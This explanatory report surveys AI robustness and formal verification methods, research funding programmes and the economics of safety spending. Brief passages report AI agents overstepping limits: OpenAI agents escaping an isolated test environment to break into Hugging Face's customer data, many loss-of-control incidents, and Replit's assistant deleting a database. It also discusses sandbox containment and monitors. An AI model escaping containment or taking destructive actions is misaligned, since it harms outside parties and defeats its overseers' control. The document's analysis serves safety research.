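A language model's inputs are harder to describe than small changes to a photograph. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model might have to try them all. Proofs are feasible only if someone can describe the relevant prompts with a compact rule.

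Bounds also tend to get looser with every layer. Ladner and Althoff (2026) concede in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers cannot yet handle a full language model, so they worked on single layers, mainly in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Researchers often study such a layer through a simpler network that imitates it, and Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the two can differ when synonyms replace the original words. They hope to link the layers into one proof by showing that every possible output of one layer falls within the inputs already covered for the next. For one layer they examined, the covered range was still about five times too small.

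*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses all 124 million weights of GPT-2. Its method checks whether the model's most likely next token stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. At one size of change, it certified 40% of prompts. However, the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. A factor of 1.5 had certified 54%, but some of those certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no wrong certificates in 450 checks, which is good evidence but not a proof.

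Memory is another obstacle. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that standard verifiers need to fit all of a network's weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single chip. They spread this load over several chips by adapting two methods used to train large models.

Developers can instead verify a small filter that screens what reaches the language model. The safeNLP networks are such filters, and one of them recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the numbers for all of them. The verifier must then prove that the filter classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover new rewordings whose numbers fall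 outside the box, or errors by the model that produces the numbers.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and outputs the most common class. It gives a certified bound without analysing the network's internals, so it works for much larger networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version of the bound in 2019.

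Adding noise means drawing from a bell-shaped cloud of pictures centred on the original. If an attacker shifts the original slightly, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the share of copies in each class can't change much. Suppose the top class has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ. After a shift of length r, the top class still has a probability of at least:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

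Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The top class is certain to win while this probability is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. No change shorter than this can alter the system's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

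Nobody knows p exactly, so the system has to estimate it from samples. If 300 noisy copies all fall in a class chosen beforehand, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. The number of samples needed grows quickly as the radius increases.

| Noisy copies, all in the same class | Lower bound for p | Certified radius with noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 3,000 | 0.999 | 1.55 |
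| 30,000 | 0.9999 | 1.86 |

The radius measures the combined length of the changes to all colour values, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a radius of 1.16 covers changing every value by up to 5/255, but not by the usual benchmark's 8/255, which gives a length of 1.74. It also doesn't cover turning one black pixel white, which changes three colour values by 1 each and gives a length of √3, or 1.73.

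Turning the camera or moving the object usually changes a picture by far more than the radius, even though a person would still recognise the object. The guarantee also covers only whether a prediction is stable, not whether it is correct. If the system misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, randomised smoothing can certify that it will keep doing so within the radius. Stronger noise allows larger radii but lowers ordinary accuracy, because it hides detail that the network needs.

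### Guaranteed Safe AI

All these guarantees concern a network's output, but people care about what happens in the world as a result. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to prove things about those consequences. Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has funded research on the idea. The approach has three components:

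- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves a limit on the chance that it doesn't

Suppose a learned system chooses the speed, v, of a warehouse robot. According to the world model, the robot reacts within 0.5 seconds and slows down by 2 metres per second every second, and people move at up to 1.5 metres per second. The specification is that the robot must have stopped before anyone can reach it. The verifier adds up the distance the robot travels before braking, its braking distance and the distance a person could cover in the meantime:

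0.5v + v²/4 + 1.5 × (0.5 + v/2) ≤ gap

If the nearest person is 5 metres away, the verifier accepts a speed of 2 metres per second, where the total is 4.25 metres, and rejects 2.5 metres per second, where the total is 5.4 metres.

The world model allows people to move in any way up to a maximum speed, instead of predicting where they will walk, and the proof has to hold for every such movement. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach because an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour may be impossible to build. The drawback is that the robot will often slow down for people who were never going to get in its way.

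### Is the world model right?

If spilled water makes the brakes half as effective, the robot needs 6.75 metres to stop instead of 4.25. The verifier still accepts a speed of 2 metres per second with a gap of 5 metres, so the robot may hit someone even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a specification that holds in the model will hold in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as n grows. A robot that makes ten decisions per second makes a million in about 28 hours. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety over that period is 37%. The true probability may be much higher, since most errors in the model will not lead to a collision.

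To guarantee 99% safety over those 28 hours, engineers need ε to be about one in 100 million. If they relied on tests alone, they would need about 300 million steps without an error in the model, or almost a year of continuous driving. The proof therefore moves part of the problem of rare failures from the learned system to the world model, rather than removing it. This helps if the model is simpler or covers something people already know a lot about, such as brakes, which engineers have studied for much longer than any particular neural network.

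Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But a model hidden in a network's weights may be of little use to people who need to audit it. A system can also do serious harm without predicting much or planning anything complicated, as Replit's assistant did when it deleted a database.

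Their more general reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down so that they can be checked, for example by giving a robot that depends on dry floors a sensor that detects water. But it doesn't show that anyone can write down every assumption that matters for a system with access to the internet.

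### Can anyone specify harm?

The warehouse specification is easy to write because it avoids the word "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification for a chatbot is much harder to write. Whether a piece of advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it "believes" is harmful would not solve the problem, because nobody can reliably read beliefs from a network.

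One proposal is to use narrower safety specifications. A specification for automated drug research could limit how toxic a proposed molecule may be, and one for a car could combine traffic rules with a ban on collisions. These specifications work well when a few measurable events account for most of the harm, but they leave gaps. For example, a robot that follows a rule against touching people can still block a fire exit.

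Another option is to write the specification in logic but use a neural network to determine whether a concept such as "injury" applies. This covers more cases but brings back the weaknesses of learned systems. If the network fails to recognise an injury, the verifier may approve an action that causes one.

### Are general systems too large to verify?

Current verifiers are far from being able to prove something about every possible output of a large language model, but a Guaranteed Safe AI system can check each output instead. The warehouse verifier uses only the proposed speed and the gap, so it can check the output of a network of any size.

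This reply works for outputs with a precise meaning, such as a robot's movements, a delivery schedule or a computer program, but not for ordinary advice. The system also has to send every action through the verifier, since an agent with a separate route to the live database could bypass the check.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that even this kind of checking has a fundamental limit, because no fixed verifier can certify every safe case above a certain complexity. A case consists of an input, an output and a policy, and its complexity is the length of the shortest program that can generate it. But Hasan's theorem rules out only proofs that a case is both safe and highly complex, and a verifier doesn't have to prove the complexity. For example, a case that includes a gigabyte of random sensor noise is extremely complex, yet a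 verifier can check that the robot's speed is below a limit with a single comparison.

### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected progress in automated reasoning to make verification easier. AI systems have since become very good at formal proof, as the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis show. They can also write verifiers. Developers used the coding agent Claude Code to create vibecheck in two months, and it finished second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner.

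People don't have to trust the AI system that writes a proof, because a much simpler program can check each step. A developer could ask an agent for a program and a proof that the program never deletes live data, and reject the program if the proof fails the check.

How much cheaper proofs would save depends on their share of a project's cost. If proofs account for 80% of the cost, making them free would make the project five times cheaper, but if they account for 20%, the total would fall by only a fifth. The proof may well be the largest cost for a piece of software with a clear specification. For a chatbot that must not harm anyone, most of the work is in the specification and the world model.

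Someone also has to check that a formal statement means what people intended. Szeider checked the Lean version of OpenAI's result and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. That result was in mathematics, where terms have exact definitions. AI systems can also draft specifications and world models, but a proof checker can't verify that a model matches the world. The main limit may become the time of people who can judge this.

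### A simple backup

Engineers can use proofs less ambitiously by verifying only a simple backup for a learned controller. A monitor switches to the backup when the machine is about to leave a safe region, the set of states from which the backup can still prevent an accident. This arrangement is called a Simplex architecture.

The warehouse robot's backup just brakes. The safe region contains every combination of speed and gap that satisfies the inequality. Several times a second, the monitor works out where the robot and the nearest person could be at the next check. If they might then be too close, it starts braking immediately. If it waited until the robot had left the safe region, braking might no longer prevent a collision.

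The proof therefore has to cover the monitor, the brakes and the inequality, but not the learned controller. If the controller is bad, the backup keeps stopping the robot, which makes it slow but not dangerous.

The safe region is harder to calculate for more complicated machines. Some researchers train a neural network to describe it and then verify that network. The 2026 competition included such problems for nine control tasks. The verifier had to prove that every state in the region respects the safety limits and that a system starting in the region stays there. The tasks involved at most six state variables and the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 weights, so this approach is still far from handling a car in traffic.

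A backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. Stopping works for a robot but not for an aircraft in flight. If a software agent works on a copy of a database, a simple program can discard the copy when something goes wrong. No backup can recall an email the agent has already sent, so irreversible actions need a check beforehand.

### How shared causes undo redundancy

The backup also depends on its sensors. If the learned controller and the monitor use the same camera, a dirty lens can make both miss the same person. To avoid this, engineers install separate channels, each able to detect the danger.

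Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million uses. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both:

shared failures: 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

separate failures that coincide: (0.9 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1/1,200,000

The channels now fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as before. Adding a third channel hardly helps if the shared cause affects it too. If failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion uses, but the shared cause still disables them all once in 10,000 uses.

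Channels can fail together even when they share no parts or code. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on a few of these.

Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each version fails on 10% of a difficult 1% of inputs and never on the rest, so that it fails on 0.1% of inputs overall. Even if failures on the difficult inputs are independent, two versions fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of all inputs, or one in 10,000. This is the same rate as if a tenth of the failures had a shared cause, although the versions have no fault in common.

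### Correlated errors between language models

Developers train language models on overlapping text with similar methods, so a second model may be a poor check on the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

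Correlated errors also distort evaluations in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no method that picks one of their answers could be right on more than 94.8% of the set. Chen's statistical model, which used only the correlations between pairs of models, predicted that all of them would be wrong on about 2%. Checking models two at a time can therefore seriously underestimate the risk that they all fail together. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

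Majority votes have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer in 87% of cases. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

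The evidence from forecasting is weaker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. However, forecasters share some error whenever an event is unpredictable. Two people who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The figure for people also comes from other research, which may not have used comparable questions.

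Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several different models to detect malicious inputs, and note that the combined failure rate falls sharply if the models fail independently. Results from Kim and colleagues and from Chen make independence doubtful. A check that works differently from the models is less likely to fail when they do. For example, a database permission that blocks deletion doesn't depend on how a model interprets a prompt, and a bumper switch that cuts a robot's power works even when the robot's cameras are dirty.

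## Research programmes and who pays for them

Several government agencies pay for research that companies are less likely to fund, such as work on better tests, mathematical proofs and defences against rare attacks.

### GARD and other early programmes

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software misread as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences protected against specific attacks defined in advance, and DARPA wanted a new generation of defences. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams in a four-year effort, which Intel described only as "multimillion-dollar".

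Much of what GARD made public was software for testing. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed in which researchers run their defences against known attacks, then vary the scenario to see whether the results still hold. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library that began outside the programme. The library covers adversarial inputs, data poisoning, and attacks that copy a model or extract information about its training data. In March 2024 DARPA handed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

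The guarantee in the programme's name is still missing. Even the best network on RobustBench misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures under attack.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, focused more on accidents than on attacks. It funded methods for showing that vehicles with learned components are safe, through proofs at the design stage and monitoring during operation. A newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), pays for a team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions to find their weaknesses.

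The US National Science Foundation opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023, partly with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Applicants had to explain how they would establish the safety of a whole system, by proof or by experiment, and not just improve one component. The first awards totalled $10.9 million.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is the DARPA programme that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies met at a workshop to agree on the research problems. DARPA and NSF launched the programme in June, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency.

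DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. Military users need systems that can work with old equipment, protect secrets, pass strict certification and sometimes act faster than a person can supervise. The programme has five research challenges in each of its three areas.

| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
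| Find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision | Build models that recognise their limits and ask for help | Withstand poisoned training data |
| Trace failures that develop over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Record where each part of a system came from and what has changed | Defend against attackers who adapt |
| Automate explanations and check that they are correct | Contain agents in secure sandboxes | Protect groups of agents when some are compromised |
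| Explain an agent's plans, tool use and memory | Correct agents while they are running | Secure systems that keep learning in use |
| Evaluate AI systems that do scientific research | Predict real performance from tests | Build credible robustness benchmarks |

The challenge on predicting real performance is partly a response to evaluation awareness. DARPA wants testers to intervene during a task instead of only watching. For example, a test of a supply-planning agent might cut off a database halfway through or close a port without warning. DARPA also wants searches for deception, tests that change over time, and estimates of both average performance and the risk of rare catastrophes. The results would feed into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

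Checking such predictions against an agent's later performance in real work will be hard in projects that last a year.

The robustness benchmarks are meant for officials who decide whether a system may go into service. Researchers would list the ways an attacker can interfere, agree on measures of performance against attackers who adapt, and turn the findings of one-off attack exercises into tests that others can repeat. RobustBench already does some of this for image classifiers, but for an agent that reads email and uses tools, researchers first have to decide which attacks to include.

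DARPA holds that the benefits of systems that keep learning in use outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining can be too slow when conditions change quickly. An attacker could gradually corrupt such a system through the incoming data. DARPA's proposed research includes ways to tell a natural change in the data from an attack, and to remove harmful data without retraining from scratch.

### Money and awards in AI Forge

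DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes university projects that cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, with several awards annually. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million each, including staff and overheads but not cloud computing. Ten projects at that cap would cost $15 million, less than a single grant that the UK government's research agency planned for its own programme.

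DARPA received nearly 130 responses, so competition for the awards is likely to be strong. Each university may submit one proposal on one challenge. Riverside Research administers the programme and passes the proposals to a governing council, which invites some teams to present their ideas and chooses the winners. The winners demonstrate their results to the council after 12 months. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and teams are expected to release their work under a permissive open-source licence.

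The first cycle had closed by August 2026, but GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, still listed no active projects or published results. New calls should follow about every six months, and NSF says the challenges will be revised on the same schedule. This lets the programme respond to new models, but a problem that takes four years to solve would need several successful applications in a row.

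DARPA plans to judge the programme partly by whether it creates a lasting partnership with shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks. Shared tools seem a realistic goal, given GARD's record, but their adoption is only an indirect measure of safety, because a benchmark can be widely used without any system becoming harder to attack.

### ARIA's first plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 with a more ambitious goal. The programme was based on the Guaranteed Safe AI framework and is due to end in late 2027. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written by the programme's first director, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another system act only when there is a proof that the action meets agreed safety limits.

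Dalrymple designed the programme's three parts to answer three objections:

- Some people doubted that anyone could specify safety in the real world. The first part would build tools with which experts could model a power grid or an epidemic and write down safety limits.
- Others thought provably safe AI would perform too badly to compete. The second part would train a controller with proven safety limits and show in simulation that it outperformed controllers without them.
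- Even a good system might find no users. The third part would put one to work in a real organisation.

The final demonstration was to cover at least one narrow field in which full use could be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing electricity grids or planning clinical trials.

Dalrymple also hoped to change what rival countries and companies expected of each other. A country that uses its most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers gives up some benefits and is still exposed to danger if its rivals do not do the same. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theory model, cooperation becomes a rational choice if the safe route takes less than about 15 years and provides more than about 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. Dalrymple suggested that the perception at the time was 30 years and 3%, and thought a successful programme could shift it to 13 years and 6%. These numbers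 are illustrative assumptions.

### The cancelled £18 million award

ARIA planned to give the whole machine-learning part to one organisation. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to a UK non-profit. Companies and universities could not host the work, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do so. Applicants needed strong security, a board whose sole mission was to ensure the technology served humanity, and at least £3.6 million in conditional promises from other funders. Proposals could include up to 10 pages on the technical plan and up to 40 on the organisation.

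ARIA stopped the competition close to the application deadline of 1 October 2025. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the award was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without it. Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. When Dalrymple mentioned this to colleagues, the agency's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

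The technical forecast has held up well for formal proof, where AI systems had produced machine-checked proofs of major results by October 2026. But the award would also have paid for a secure organisation with unusually strict governance, which better commercial models cannot replace.

ARIA then cancelled a second call, for applications in physical systems such as energy networks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the plan had relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, and that AI progress had proved this wrong. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if a malicious user can get an equally dangerous model without one.

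Projects that had already started in this area could continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients, and is now working with companies to test possible uses.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, and the £18 million would go towards verification tools.

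### Tools for large numbers of proofs

Existing proof software was designed for people, who write proofs slowly and store them as text files. ARIA is funding a shared database in which many AI agents can work on programs, specifications and proofs at the same time. The database could reject any new entry that lacks a valid proof. Every theorem in it would then be true, provided the proof checker works and the starting assumptions are sound.

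Some systems are too complicated for a direct proof. Ammann's example is a neural network that has to keep a power grid stable. One alternative is to find a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the grid. If that number always falls until the grid is back in its normal state, the grid is stable. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so ARIA wants AI systems to do the search.

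Other projects study how people can review the specifications. ARIA is looking for ways to show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and for fair ways to decide how much risk is acceptable when the people affected disagree.

### ARIA's £20 million for cybersecurity

ARIA chose cybersecurity as the first application because software is easier to specify than a power grid and AI has made attacks cheaper. An earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, had shown that formally verified software could withstand expert attackers, even on a helicopter. The obstacle was the labour that verification required. According to ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly one and a half lines per person per working day.

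AI could lower this cost considerably. In a 2025 test cited by ARIA, language models given only a specification produced a verified program for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. These were benchmark tasks, however, and a component for real use must also be fast, easy to maintain and compatible with existing systems.

The £20 million call offers three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build and verify security software. A separate "red team" gets £2 million to £3 million to attack it. The teams work in eight-week cycles. The blue teams build for six weeks while the red team studies their work, then the red team attacks for one week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The work runs from September 2026 to November 2027, which allows about eight cycles at most.

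One suggested target is the software that manages a private network built with WireGuard, a widely used encryption protocol. This software decides which devices may connect to each other. A team would have to prove that only authorised devices can find and reach a protected machine, and that this remains true when someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works.

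ARIA will judge the teams by how precise their specifications are, how realistic their assumptions about attackers are, how well the software survives the red team, and whether anyone is likely to use it. The teams must publish their specifications and proofs. Surviving a week of attacks is limited evidence on its own, but the red team can find errors that a proof would not reveal, such as a type of attack missing from the specification.

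According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page in November 2026, the winners were still to be announced "in the coming months", and the call remained open to more blue teams. It is therefore too early to say whether the new plan works.

ARIA first wanted to prove that AI systems would act safely in the physical world, but its main demonstrations will now concern ordinary software that AI helps to write. A verified network barrier could stop a hijacked agent from reaching a water plant's controls, but it would not make the agent more robust or help anyone predict which tasks it will get right.

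### Other funders and the share of research

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also gives out grants. Its Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control, with up to £1 million available per project. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, asked in early 2025 for proposals on 21 topics in technical AI safety, including adversarial attacks, and expected to spend about $40 million. Companies do most of their safety research in-house but sometimes fund outsiders, as OpenAI did with a $10 million grant programme in 2023.

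In 2025, researchers and officials from several countries agreed on a broader list of priorities, the Singapore Consensus. It divides technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Robustness and verification belong mainly to development, and monitoring and intervention belong to control. The Consensus has no budget of its own.

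CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. The figure covers much more than robustness, leaves out most unpublished work inside companies, and predates most of today's agents. Article counts are also a poor measure of spending, because one experiment on a large model can cost more than many theoretical papers.

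Estimates of spending depend heavily on definitions. ARIA's £20 million call could count as AI safety or as cybersecurity. A company that makes its coding agent less likely to delete a database is improving safety, but it may record the work as product development.

### How the EU AI Act creates demand

Laws can also lead companies to pay for robustness by making it a condition of selling a product. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit.

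Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backups, and protect it against threats such as data poisoning and adversarial inputs. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs distort its later training.

A company that sells software for screening job applicants would therefore need evidence that the software still works when applicants use unusual file formats or hide instructions in their CVs. This creates a market for tests and defences even if the company's customers would not have asked for them. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher if it is a large company.

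Article 15 sets no numerical limits like those in aviation. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the system's purpose and the state of the technology, and technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. European regulators therefore need tests credible enough to support a decision about whether a system may be used, much like the military officials whom AI Forge is meant to help.

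The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The delay gives standards bodies and companies more time to develop suitable tests, but it gives companies less reason to buy them now. A company that expected to need evidence of robustness in 2026 can put off much of the spending on it for more than a year.

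## Whether spending on these properties reduces risk

A company that sells an AI system loses customers when the system fails them, so it has a reason to pay for robustness and predictability itself. The case for governments and charities to spend on these properties depends on harms and benefits that the company doesn't take into account, while the case against depends largely on how people use more reliable systems.

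### Why companies may spend too little

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies to AI a standard argument from the economics of product safety, that markets reward companies for protecting their customers but not for protecting people who never bought the product. Suppose a fix costs $3 million and would prevent $2 million of harm to a company's customers and $5 million of harm to other people. The fix is worth making, but the company would lose money on it unless it had to pay for the other people's losses.

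Markets also protect customers poorly when customers can't judge how safe a product is. A buyer who tries an agent on 300 tasks has a 97% chance of seeing no failure if the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, and a 74% chance if it fails once in 1,000. Both agents will usually look perfect, so the maker of the more reliable one can't easily charge more for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace.

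Research results are also easy to share. If a new set of tests costs $3 million and is worth $1 million to each of ten companies, it is a good investment for the group but a bad one for any single company. Each would prefer to wait for another to pay, a problem that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls free-riding. Some research problems have no early commercial payoff, which is DARPA's reason for funding AI Forge.

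Most of this work is theoretical. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), studies of other industries have found that companies tend to underinvest in safety when competition is strong, fixed costs are high and each extra customer costs little to serve. The market for general-purpose AI fits that description, but the report found no direct studies of safety investment in it. It adds that a company may spend more on safety than short-term competition would suggest in order to protect its reputation.

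### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

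California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

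*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. If every lab does have this problem, the case for shared research is stronger, because one good solution would help all of them.

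The lawsuit could make OpenAI bear more of the cost of such failures. Bonta wants a court to order changes in the company's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, far too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count the violations differently, but having to change its practices and give up profits would probably matter more to the company.

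*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposes holding developers liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harm from deploying powerful systems whose behaviour they can't predict. Under such a rule, developers couldn't use unpredictability as an excuse, so they would have a reason to pay for better forecasts of how their systems will behave.

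Liability works less well when nobody can trace the harm or when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Insurers could charge careless developers more before anything goes wrong. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a mixed record in other industries, where insurers have audited clients and funded safety research but have also underpriced risk to win business.

### The call for a third of research budgets

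In a 2024 paper in *Science*, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and 22 co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

They argue that more computing power alone will not solve the main safety problems, and that some aspects of robustness stay the same or get worse as models grow. Only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, so there could be useful results that nobody had looked for. They also argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They concede that technical work might not solve the problems in time.

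The third would cover much more than robustness and predictability, including interpretability, bias, dangerous capabilities and defences against misuse. The paper describes the amount as comparable to spending on capabilities, but gives no calculation to show why the share should be a third rather than a tenth or a half.

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several experts thought that a rule tying safety spending to capability spending could reduce many kinds of risk, but they doubted that anyone could separate the two categories or stop companies from gaming the rule. A company could meet its quota by relabelling ordinary product testing as safety research. Some cared more about the quality of the spending than the amount, and one worried that such a rule could favour large companies.

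A fixed share also makes safety spending depend on how much a company spends on everything else. If a company's research budget doubles because it buys twice as many chips, its safety budget must double too, whether or not there are twice as many good safety projects. The proposal is easier to defend as a way to correct very low spending than as an estimate of the best amount.

### Do customers already pay for reliability?

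Companies that buy AI models pay for reliability, and competition between them can increase this spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each company. The companies then decide how much more training to pay for and compete for customers.

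In this model, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. An agency with fewer costly accidents can win business from its rivals, which benefits that agency but not the industry. The developer may spend too little, because it receives only part of the value of its work. If extra training would be worth $10 million to the agencies and the developer could recover half of that in fees, it would pay for the training only if it cost less than $5 million.

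Tsoy's results cover everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, and exclude catastrophic risks. They suggest that a grant to make travel chatbots more reliable would mostly replace private money. A grant to improve the underlying model or to prevent harm to outsiders like Hugging Face could add more. Regulators could instead set a minimum safety level. In Tsoy's model, this raises spending, but a strict minimum cuts profits and might drive the developer out of the market.

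### Bad goals and bad users

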